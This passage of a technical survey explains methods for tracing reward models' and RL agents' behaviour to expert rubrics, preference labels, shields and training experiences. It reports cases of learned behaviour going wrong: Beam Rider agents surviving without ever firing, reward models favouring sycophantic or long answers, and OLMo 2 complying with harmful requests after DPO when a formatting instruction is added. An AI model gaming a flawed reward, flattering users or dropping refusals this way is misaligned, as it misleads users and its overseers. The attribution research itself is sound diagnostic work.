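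The scores themselves are harder to explain because another language model usually assigns them. *Autorubric* (2026) calls such rewards interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable". It trained a model on 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria curated by experts. The average score on prompts held back from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the true gain may be smaller because the researchers also used those prompts to choose the best version of the model. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. An expert's criterion can therefore be part of the reward but have little effect on the model's answers.

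Experts don't always write the criteria in a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write them from a reference answer and label each one as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. If an expert wrote the reference answer, the rubric contains only the model's interpretation of that expert's judgement. An investigator would need both the reference answer and the rubric to tell whether a criterion came from the expert or the model.

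Yazdani, Souri and colleagues' *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces adding up points with a statistical model developed for analysing tests, which estimates overall quality from the pattern of passed and failed criteria. Training with it gave an average score 1.7 points higher than a standard method across four sets of tasks, with larger gains on hard criteria. But the points an expert assigned no longer determine how much a criterion counts, so the record of the reward would also need to include the fitted model.

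Another approach gives the reward model a fixed set of named concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, including correctness, safety and verbosity. One network scores a response on each concept, a second sets the weights according to the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. If safety has a weight of 2 and two responses to a prompt differ by 0.5 on it, safety accounts for 1 point of the difference between their rewards. An investigator can read that from the model, but cannot see why the second network set the weight to 2 for that prompt.

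GPT-4o produced the concept labels, although the caption of the paper's overview diagram calls them "human-annotated". A readable name can make a reward look closer to human judgement than it is. The researchers reduced the amount of labelling needed by choosing the labels likely to teach the model most. The concept scores became accurate sooner than with randomly chosen labels, and the model predicted preferences about equally well with either method.

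Laguna and colleagues also criticise an earlier model of this kind, ArmoRM, for repeated concept definitions and uneven labelling. *reward-lens* (2026) searched inside ArmoRM for six concepts, such as helpfulness and formality, and found that its reward did not align closely with any of them. The highest alignment was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary reward model. This suggests that having named parts doesn't make the inside of a network simpler. ArmoRM's named scores could still be right, because a model that combines many concepts may not depend heavily on any one.

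Some newer reward models learn concepts that no expert defined. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network that separates the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Developers can see which features raised a score and change those features' weights, and the model outperformed conventional reward models on several tasks. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) explains that people infer what such features mean from examples that strongly activate them, so the names are interpretations added later.

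Editing responses is one way to check a description of what a reward model favours. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates such descriptions, for example "adds supporting details", then adds the described behaviour to some responses and removes it from others. A description passes if the reward rises when the behaviour is added and falls when it is removed. This tests whether the behaviour affects the reward, but not whether any expert asked for it.

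*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates individual people's influence by splitting each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a part specific to that user. The method recovered differences that the researchers had planted in synthetic data, and they then applied it to two real datasets. An investigator could use it to tell whether a preference for blunt answers is shared by the whole group or specific to one reviewer.

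### Rules kept outside the learned weights

Experts can also write rules that stay outside the agent's neural network. A *shield* is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Suppose a traffic engineer forbids accelerating when the view is blocked. The car proposes to accelerate, the shield makes it brake, and the log records the time, the proposed action, the rule and the engineer's name. This one decision can be traced exactly to the engineer, because the car would have accelerated without the rule.

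*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) extends shields from safety rules to user preferences. A robot learns by Q-learning to cross a grid with obstacles, and each user chooses a preference, such as passing obstacles clockwise. At each step, the shield first replaces the agent's action with a random safe one if the action is unsafe. It then switches to the user's preferred action if that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as the current action's. Whenever the shield changes the agent's action, the robot explains the change by contrasting the two actions.

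The condition on Q-values limits the user's influence once the robot stops exploring. The robot then always picks the action with the highest value, so a preferred action can replace a safe choice only if the two are tied. Most of the user's influence therefore comes earlier, when the shield redirects the robot's exploratory moves. Preferences for going north or clockwise helped the robot collect reward sooner, while preferences for going south or anticlockwise slowed it down. The redirected moves also changed the Q-values the robot learned, so it might later go clockwise because of the user's preference without an override in the log.

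The car could learn in the same way. If the shield makes it brake at blocked junctions throughout training, it may start to brake there unprompted, or it may keep proposing to accelerate and depend on the shield. An empty log entry could mean either that the engineer had no influence or that the engineer's rule taught the car to brake. Developers could find out which by training a second car without the shield and comparing the actions the two propose.

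Angelopoulos and colleagues also asked 26 people to rate how well they understood the robot. Ratings were highest when the robot both followed their preferences and explained its choices. When it only explained its choices, ratings were no higher than when it did neither. The study didn't test whether people understood the robot as well as they thought they did.

When software calculates a shield from a model of the environment, the result is often a table of permitted actions too large to read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a shield with 232,216 entries for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, and explain it with small decision trees. The first tree, with 57 nodes, sorts situations by how dangerous they are. Others, averaging about 45 nodes, show which actions the shield allows. In one illustration, braking is the only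 action allowed because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away.

The first tree classifies every situation as the shield does. An investigator can also trace a blocked action to choices people made. In a grid world with slippery ice, for example, the shield blocked one move because it carried an 8 percent chance of falling into a hole, above the designers' limit of 7.5 percent. Rieder and colleagues measured the trees' size but have not yet tested them with users. When the shield permits several actions, the trees don't explain which one the agent takes, because the learned policy makes that choice.

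### A readable reward doesn't make the policy readable

The agent in the aircraft experiments is easier to examine than most because it plans ahead using the reward tree. At each step it evaluates many sequences of ten actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the rewards of the leaves along each predicted path, and takes the first action of the best sequence. An investigator can therefore compare the leaves predicted for the chosen plan with those predicted for a rejected one. Bewley and colleagues intend to base explanations on such comparisons.

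The predictions, however, come from five neural networks. If a car used the same method and its networks wrongly predicted that a cyclist would stop, the plan to accelerate would appear to stay in the safe leaf. The car would then accelerate, even though the reward tree penalises the actual outcome. An investigator could read the whole tree without finding the error, because the error is in the networks' prediction.

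Most agents don't consult the reward function when they act, and they may not have learned the behaviour it rewards most. This happened with the car that Bewley and Lecue trained on people's labels. Its reward tree gave the highest reward for reaching the goal, but in the run they examined, the agent never fully prioritised the goal. Early in training it learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards, and after that it mostly settled for leaves with moderate rewards. Visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined.

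The researchers could see this because they had counted how many steps the agent spent in each leaf during every episode. Two episodes near the end both ranked in the top tenth by learned reward. In one, the car went to the goal, and in the other, it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. A count of leaf visits is easy to record and shows which parts of the reward the agent is earning, but not what in the car's network made it drive ahead.

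A better match to the experts' preferences doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. On Follow and Land, the aircraft trees predicted the direction of the preferences more accurately than the neural networks, but the agents trained on the trees had higher regret.

Reading the reward can still help to predict what an agent will do. Kalra and Brown's tree for Beam Rider gave no reward to moments when an enemy ship had just been destroyed. The screen flashes yellow both then and when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two events. The researchers noticed this before training any agents. Agents trained on the tree then moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on the neural reward model did the same, but nobody could have predicted that by reading the model. Reading the tree revealed the fault early, but the researchers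 had to train an agent to find out whether the fault would lead to reckless firing, no firing or nothing unusual.

Researchers can also fit a separate tree to a finished policy's actions, but this gives a post-hoc explanation with its own errors. A reward tree is used to train the agent, so it reliably shows what training rewarded, even when the agent learned something else.

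## Tracing a neural reward model to individual preference labels

A neural reward model has no leaves for an investigator to look up. To find out what one preference label contributed, the investigator could delete it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for 15,000 labels would take 15,000 training runs. An *influence function* is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training item had slightly more or less weight.

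### How the formula works

Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s while studying estimates that a few unusual data points cannot distort. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to preference labels.

A reward model's *loss* on a label is −log P, where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the reviewer's actual choice. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L as small as possible. The effect of one label, i, with loss ℓᵢ, then follows in five steps:

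1. At the trained parameters θ*, the average loss is at its lowest point, so its slope is zero: ∇L(θ*) = 0.
2. Label i now gets a small extra weight ε. The lowest point moves to θ* + Δ, where ∇L(θ* + Δ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ* + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, the slope of L changes in proportion to Δ, so ∇L(θ* + Δ) ≈ HΔ. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply L curves in each direction.
4. Combining the last two steps gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.
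5. To get the effect on some measured quantity f, the investigator multiplies by the slope of f. Per unit of extra weight, this gives

influence of label i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter w, the reward for every extra 100 words. It learns from 100 labels, each comparing two answers that differ by 100 words, and 60 favour the longer answer. The fitted w is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405. The loss on a label that favours the shorter answer has a slope of 0.6, and H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the label's influence on w is −0.6/0.24 = −2.5. Removing that label means setting ε to −1/100, so w should rise by 0.025. Refitting the model to the other 99 labels gives ln(60/39) ≈ 0.431, a rise of about 0.025.

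In this small model, every label that favours the shorter response has the same influence, but in a neural network, a label's influence also depends on what the two responses contain.

Min and colleagues measure the reward model's loss on a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels they trust. A training label is suspect if it has a positive influence on this loss, because giving that label more weight would make the reward model fit the trusted labels less well.

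The formula estimates a label's replay effect on the reward model, not its effect on a policy later trained on that model's rewards. It also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, but neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, defend the method by arguing that preference losses are convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss is convex in the gap between two rewards but generally not in the network's parameters, so the estimates need testing.

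### Making it affordable

Min and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, but adjusted only about 42 million parameters. Even so, H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take roughly 7 petabytes to store. Instead of building H, they used an existing approximation called DataInf, which needs only the *gradient* of each label (the list of slopes ∇ℓᵢ) and the dot products between gradients. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.

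The gradients are also large, at 160 megabytes each, so 100,000 labels would need 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each entry by +1 or −1 at random, and summing the entries within each of 65,536 equal-sized groups. They use the same shuffle and signs for every label. Each compressed gradient takes 256 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them fit in 24.4 gigabytes.

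This works because it roughly preserves dot products. Suppose two entries fall into the same group, with values a₁ and a₂ in one gradient and b₁ and b₂ in another. With random signs s₁ and s₂, the product of the two sums is

(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂)(s₁b₁ + s₂b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The first two terms are the dot product. The last term is equally likely to be added or subtracted, so these errors tend to cancel across many groups.

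For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. The two versions detected biased labels about equally well. An investigator can also save the compressed gradients, so that a new question requires computing gradients only for the new validation examples.

### Finding biased labels

To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biases in a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. They used two training sets of 15,000 labels each. In one, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour the longer response. In the other, they flipped 4.17 percent to favour the more sycophantic response, using sycophancy scores from two language models. They then ranked the labels by influence. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter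 response, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic response.

The researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scored 0.80 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. Detectors that rank labels by the reward model's confidence or by a label's distance from the validation examples scored about 0.6 at best. Influence also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms, though much stronger language models are now available.

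The detector has an AUC of 0.80, but to catch 80 percent of the labels flipped for length, it would also have to flag about 34 percent of the unflipped ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly 5,500 labels to find 790 flipped ones, or about one in seven.

The method also found questionable labels that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues took the 100 most suspect labels from the original dataset, along with 100 random ones, and four annotators judged the responses again without seeing the original labels. Two of the annotators had co-written the paper. When the researchers ranked labels for length bias, the annotators disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspect labels and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 and 33. Since they disagreed with a third of the random labels in the sycophancy test, some of the labels the paper calls "mislabeled" probably reflect ordinary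 differences of opinion.

The researchers also flipped the most suspect labels in the altered datasets and retrained the reward models. When they flipped as many labels as they had planted, accuracy on the concise validation set rose from 49.9 to 59.4 percent, while accuracy on comparisons where people had preferred the longer response fell from 44.9 to 40.8 percent. This confirms that the labels affected the reward model in the predicted direction. But the researchers had used the concise set to select the labels, so the gain on that set doesn't show that the model improved in general. The paper's figures also imply that the model trained on unaltered labels agreed with only about 49 percent of all the length validation labels, which is no better than chance.

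### Choosing the standard

When Min and colleagues used a validation set in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, and the flipped labels looked like some of the most helpful ones. Influence therefore measures whether a label moves the reward model towards or away from the standard set by the validation examples, not whether the label is wrong. The validation examples also need to resemble the training data. The AUC was 0.620 when the concise examples came from another dataset, which had different kinds of prompts and whose responses came from a newer model.

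About 50 validation examples were enough for good results, so a busy expert could supply them. For example, a pharmacist could compare 50 pairs of answers about drug interactions, and an investigator could then search a much larger dataset for labels that push the reward model away from the pharmacist's judgement.

Min and colleagues simulated a version of this with an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Each judged responses by adding up scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted the scores differently. Alice gave verbosity a weight of −0.33, while one version of Bob gave it 3. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice 432. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, calculated how much each one influenced the model's loss on Alice's labels, and split Bob's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half. They then used a standard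 classification algorithm to find the weights that best separated the two halves, and gave Bob those weights.

Bob's labels initially matched Alice's about 73 percent of the time. Min and colleagues report that this agreement rose by 15.8 percent and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2 percent. No real experts took part. People had supplied the scores for the original dataset, but Alice and Bob were only sets of weights. Because both used the same scores, Bob never misjudged whether an answer was correct, as a real non-expert might. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a real labeller would be unlikely to revise their approach based on thousands of influence scores.

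### From one response back to the labels

An investigator may start with a bad response instead of a standard. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user wants to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the language model suggests leggings or high-rise jeans. Their method, XRLHF, looks for the preference labels that led to such a response.

The last layer of a reward model turns a list of numbers, called features, into a reward by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. XRLHF represents the response by its features. It represents each label by the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The search then has three steps:

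1. Find the point closest to the response within the *convex hull* of the labels, which is the set of all weighted averages of the label points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the response is already inside the hull, this point is the response itself.
2. Rank the labels by their distance from that point.
3. Add labels to the explanation, nearest first, until some weighted average of them reproduces the point.

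Suppose there are only two features and the response is at (2, 1). The nearest label, A, is at (2, 0) and the next, B, is at (2, 3). A alone can't reproduce the response, but two-thirds of A plus one-third of B gives exactly (2, 1), so the search stops and returns A and B with those weights.

In the interview example, one of the identified labels came from a conversation in which the user had asked for comfortable, casual trousers. The preferred answer recommended leggings. That was reasonable advice for that user, so the reviewer made no mistake in choosing it, even if the label contributed to the bad response. Another label, about interview clothes, favoured an answer that suggested seeing a stylist. Liu and colleagues think this may have led the model to recommend something stylish, which seems more speculative.

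XRLHF then tries to undo the effect of the labels it has found. It reverses the original training by adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices less probable. It trains the policy on the revised rewards for the prompts that had bad responses, with a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour on the others. In the experiments, the policy answered 500 prompts, and about a quarter of the responses counted as unsatisfactory. XRLHF traced these to roughly 2 percent of the reward model's labels.

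The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning. ReMax is an alternative to PPO.

| Task and model | PPO | PPO with XRLHF | ReMax | ReMax with XRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
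| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Gains were 6 to 13 percentage points when separate reward models were used as judges. These gains are weaker evidence because the same models had helped identify the unsatisfactory responses.

### Does a high reward explain the response?

A policy trained with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting model depends on how a response's reward compares with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues instead reason that the reward model must have given a high reward to any response the policy wrote, so explaining that reward is enough to explain the response. Suppose the reward model gives the leggings answer 5 and an answer recommending smart trousers 7. The 5 may be high compared with rewards for other prompts, but training would push the policy towards the smart trousers. If the rewards were −3 and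 −5, training would push it towards the leggings answer, even though that answer's reward is low.

The trained policy's answers also depend on the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes the leggings answer 100 times as often as the other one. If the leggings answer's reward is lower by 2 and the penalty strength β is 1, the trained policy would still write it about 14 times as often. The preference labels would have made the leggings answer less likely, so an explanation of why the policy favors it should cite the starting model.

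One solution would be to ask why the policy wrote this response rather than a particular alternative. The difference between the two responses' features is the same kind of object as a label, so XRLHF could decompose that difference instead. An influence function can also answer this question if f is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

Other mixes of labels may fit the same response. In the two-feature example, half of a label at (5, 1) plus half of one at (−1, 1) would also give (2, 1). XRLHF selects A and B because they are closer, but closeness doesn't show that they had more effect on training.

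A more basic problem is that the decomposition doesn't depend on how the reward model learned its weights. If the response's features are two-thirds of A plus one-third of B, its reward is the same mixture of A's and B's reward gaps for any weights on those features, even if A and B were never in the training set. An influence function avoids this problem because it estimates how the trained parameters depend on each label.

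Liu and colleagues present the improved responses as evidence of fidelity. The judges preferred the new response 69 to 81 percent of the time on prompts that had received unsatisfactory responses. But reversing the training on labels that resemble a response will usually lower that response's reward, even if those labels had not raised it. The original responses were also selected because they had scored badly, so a second attempt by the unchanged policy might often have beaten them.

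The paper doesn't compare XRLHF with unlearning the same number of random labels and then training the policy in the same way, so its experiments don't show whether XRLHF's choice of labels is important. Its appendix tests only the effect of removing the penalty that protects other prompts. The penalty is important because, without it, the win rate across all 500 prompts falls to between 32 and 51 percent, even though the win rate on the problem prompts rises to between 83 and 92 percent.

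### When labels train the policy directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is one of the methods that skip the reward model. Each response y gets a score

u(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes the response, π₀(y) is the probability before DPO, and β is a constant. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely. The scores then take the place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

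The derivation of the influence function still applies to DPO, except that θ now contains the policy's own parameters. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju could calculate influence only for the reward model when they used PPO, but could calculate it for the language model itself when they used DPO. If all the labels were collected before DPO training, a label's replay effect and interventional effect are the same, and retraining without that label measures both.

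*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that DPO depends only on the difference between two scores, so training on an individual label doesn't necessarily make the expert's preferred response more likely. Suppose the policy originally produced each of two responses 10 percent of the time. If training lowers the preferred response to 8 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent, the policy fits the label much better, even though it produces the preferred response less often.

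Several methods simplify the influence calculation for DPO. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) leaves out the Hessian and scores each label by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of a validation set. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) scores labels during training and drops those with negative scores, which allowed the policy to reach a target performance in substantially fewer steps. Other methods use a *probe*, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), simple probes approximate a version of the influence function, perform about as well, and are more than ten times faster.

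In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri checked a probe by retraining. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released versions from before and after DPO. The earlier version refused certain harmful requests, but the later one often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each one, they ran both versions' responses through the earlier model, recorded its internal activity and subtracted one record from the other. They averaged these differences to get their probe. They then calculated a similar difference between the preferred and rejected responses for each of the 378,000 labels, and ranked the labels by how closely the direction of that difference matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied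 with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the 30,000 labels that the probe ranked highest and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. This was better than removing labels at random or using a gradient-based method or a language model to choose them. When the researchers removed far fewer labels, however, the gradient-based method and the language model both did better than the probe. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

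This is stronger evidence than XRLHF's win rates because the researchers deleted the labels, trained again and included a random comparison. It shows that the 30,000 labels, about 8 percent of the dataset, together contributed to the behaviour, but not how much each label contributed. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that many labels were wrong. But swapping also adds thousands of examples that favour refusal, so it should have a larger effect than deletion even if the original labels were deliberate.

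The dataset's developers had several language models answer each prompt, then had GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. They labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random one of the others as rejected. No human expert had chosen between these responses, so an investigator looking for the human judgement behind the behaviour would have to examine the rubric and the decision to let GPT-4o apply it.

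### Behaviour with no single source

Attribution may work less well for behaviours that many training examples teach. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) tested probes, gradient-based methods and language-model judges on a later OLMo model. The researchers removed the examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour and retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the main exception. For instance, removing 10 percent of the documents didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2 percent of all the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

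These experiments used example responses instead of preference labels, so the results may not carry over to DPO, though the likely explanation could apply to both. Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the model's general assistant-like behaviours, so the remaining examples can probably teach a behaviour even after the most suspicious ones are removed.

The behaviour may also come from an earlier stage of training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured how often models agreed with stereotypes about demographic groups. The rate rose from below 40 percent to above 80 percent over training, but most of the increase came before PPO or DPO, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses in the preference dataset. The same expert choice was therefore used twice, first as a demonstration and then as a comparison. An investigator who calculated influence only for the second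 stage would miss most of that choice's effect.

When no individual label stands out, an investigator can look for patterns across the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' biases to patterns in their training data and concludes that standard training can magnify subtle ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) searches for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses, so that developers can decide which ones the model should learn. A related article, Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026), reports that the company can predict before training which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the model learned.

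A reward model might score flattering answers higher because hundreds of reviewers each preferred a slightly more flattering answer. Records of who gave each label, and under which guidelines, would help an investigator narrow down the cause.

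## Tracing an agent's actions to individual training experiences

An agent learns to act on a reward through its training experiences, so explaining a decision requires tracing those experiences as well as the labels or rules that shaped the reward. For example, a car penalized for leaving the road learns nothing from the penalty until it leaves the road, and each departure adds an entry to the training log. If the agent is small enough, an investigator can replay the log without certain entries to see exactly which of them a decision depended on. With a neural network, the investigator usually has to estimate this.

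### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

The agent that Irfan and colleagues used for D'BEAST stores its Q-values in a table. It drives a 232-metre loop in a simulated town, with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who crosses in most training runs. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedal, based on seven features such as its speed and its distance from an object. It earns reward for making progress and finishing. The penalty is 100 for leaving the road, which also ends the run, and 1 for minor hazards such as touching the edge of the lane.

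The researchers call an update a *bad experience* if it involves one of these hazards. They replayed the log three times from the same starting table. The first replay kept everything and reproduced the trained agent exactly. The second omitted the bad experiences. The third kept them but removed their penalties, so leaving the road still ended the run but incurred no extra penalty. Training had six stages, each starting with the table from the previous one. The table below shows how many times each version reached the goal from 40 test starts.

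| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences omitted | Only their penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the agent needed both its mistakes and their penalties. On the loop and with the pedestrian, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the mistakes entirely. An agent that keeps a mistake without its penalty still learns from the progress it made just before the hazard, so it can come to favor the dangerous action.

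Omitting mistakes can also leave an action's value at an unrealistically high starting level. In a toy task with a cliff, the value of stepping towards the edge stayed at 0 when the researchers omitted the falls, compared with −109 in the unaltered agent. The altered agent repeatedly went over the edge until time ran out.

The full-task result doesn't show that the mistakes were more important than other experiences. They made up 22 percent of the updates replayed for that stage, and the researchers didn't test removing the same number of ordinary updates. In three of the other stages, neither change made much difference.

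### One mistake in episode 435

To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at runs in which an altered agent failed and the full agent succeeded from the same start. Among the altered agent's last ten decisions in each failed run, they took the latest one where the full agent would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that the full agent's choice depended on. After merging duplicates, they had 47 decisions. In 46 of them, changing a small group of bad experiences made the full agent choose the altered agent's action. The median group contained one experience.

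In one of these decisions, the full agent steered left and braked, while the failing agent drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. The search traced the full agent's choice to training episode 435, in which driving straight in the same situation had taken the car off the road. The resulting update lowered that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53.

After the complete replay, the Q-value of braking left is 6.14 higher than that of driving straight. Without the experience from episode 435, it is 1.49 lower, so the agent drives straight. If the experience stays in the log without its penalty, the Q-value of braking left is 0.48 higher, and the agent still brakes left. The experience shifts the margin by 7.63. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of this, and the other 1.97 comes from the rest of that step's reward and the end of the run.

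The 5.66 is the replay effect of applying one expert input, the designer's penalty, on one occasion. Few methods connect an expert input to a decision this directly. Episode 435 was decisive, but dozens of earlier attempts had also shaped the agent's estimate of the action's value. Given a penalty of 100, the drop from 41.65 to 32.53 means that the update in episode 435 moved the value about 6.5 percent of the way to its new target. Under the agent's step-size rule, this corresponds to roughly the hundredth update of that table entry.

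Irfan and colleagues found that removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the decision, as expected when each situation has its own table entries. Removing ordinary experiences of the failing action in the same situation changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which the log contained such experiences, so the mistakes were not always the only explanation. Many choices on the full task were also close, with a median gap of 0.009 between the best two actions, and a small change can easily reverse such choices.

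The full agent rarely met the explained situations, because they lay on the failing agent's route. The researchers therefore let the failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the full agent. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs, but failed in all 9 with the explaining experiences removed. In the other six runs, the handover came too late for either version to recover.

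### Who was driving?

During training, a rule-based teacher program chose some of the D'BEAST agent's actions. It demonstrated parts of the task and sometimes took over when the car had to yield. For every update, a log field shows whether the agent or the teacher chose the action.

Irfan and colleagues don't use this field in their results. They select bad experiences by hazard type, regardless of who was driving, and their explanation of the junction decision gives the episode, the action and the hazard. A developer could look up the source of each experience in the 46 groups and count how many came from the teacher. This would separate the agent's own mistakes from any the teacher made while demonstrating.

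The count would still miss the teacher's successes. If the teacher brakes in time for a pedestrian, no hazard occurs, so the update doesn't qualify as a bad experience and the search cannot select it. An agent might yield because of a hundred successful interventions, but D'BEAST would still search only the bad experiences for an explanation. The search would have to include ordinary experiences to find a good teacher's influence.

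### Earlier searches through fixed data

Some earlier methods avoided the problem of changing data by studying agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) looked for transitions in previously collected data whose removal would change the estimate of a policy's value. As Rege points out, their method shows how sensitive the evaluation is to a transition, not how the transition affected what an agent learned. An expert could use it to check whether a favourable estimate depends on a few doubtful records.

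Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) attributed an agent's decisions to clusters of trajectories by retraining it without each cluster in turn and observing how its decisions changed. Some of the clusters contained hazardous behaviour. Because the agent collected no data of its own, retraining measured the replay effect and the interventional effect at once. But if a cluster contains demonstrations by several instructors, this method can't separate their effects.

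### Estimating influence from gradients

TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining by estimating how far each use of a training item moved some quantity f that the investigator cares about:

TracIn(z) = Σ η ∇f(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The sum covers every update that used item z. Here η is the learning rate, θ is the network's parameters just before the update, and ℓ is the loss on the item. An update moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ, so multiplying by the slope of f gives roughly how much that item lowered f. Unlike the influence function used for reward models, the formula needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has finished. But it leaves out how later updates amplify or undo the change.

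*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts TracIn to PPO. It replaces the loss with the objective that PPO maximises, so a positive score means that a record raised f. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an *advantage estimate*, which is the algorithm's estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose a car's policy has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of braking, and θ is 0, so the car brakes half the time. To find out what made braking more likely, an investigator sets f to the logarithm of its probability, which has a slope of 0.5. In one record the car accelerated, with an advantage estimate of −2. The slope of PPO's objective on that record is −2 × −0.5 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the record's score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The score is positive because accelerating went badly, so training on the record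 made braking more likely. The actual update moves θ to 0.1 and raises the logarithm by 0.049, close to the estimate.

Hu and colleagues apply the formula to one round of training at a time. Within a round, PPO learns from a fixed batch of records, so no record can change the data that PPO learns from later in that round. This makes the calculation manageable, but the scores only show which records in the latest batch pushed the policy towards braking, not which experiences made the finished agent brake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a score can't be read as a definite statement about what would have happened without a record.

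### Harmful records and the stages of learning

Hu and colleagues also used the method to find records that seemed to harm the agent's performance, using a stand-in for expected return as f. The most harmful records typically had inaccurate advantage estimates. In a small grid world, for example, the algorithm estimated that a move away from the goal was better than usual. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the researchers ran the agent many times from the same states and actions to get better estimates. For many of the harmful records, the original estimate had the wrong sign.

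A training record can push the policy the wrong way even when the reward rule is right and the expert's demonstration is sound, because the algorithm can misjudge how good the action was. An investigator who finds a harmful record should therefore compare its reward with its advantage estimate before questioning the person responsible for the reward.

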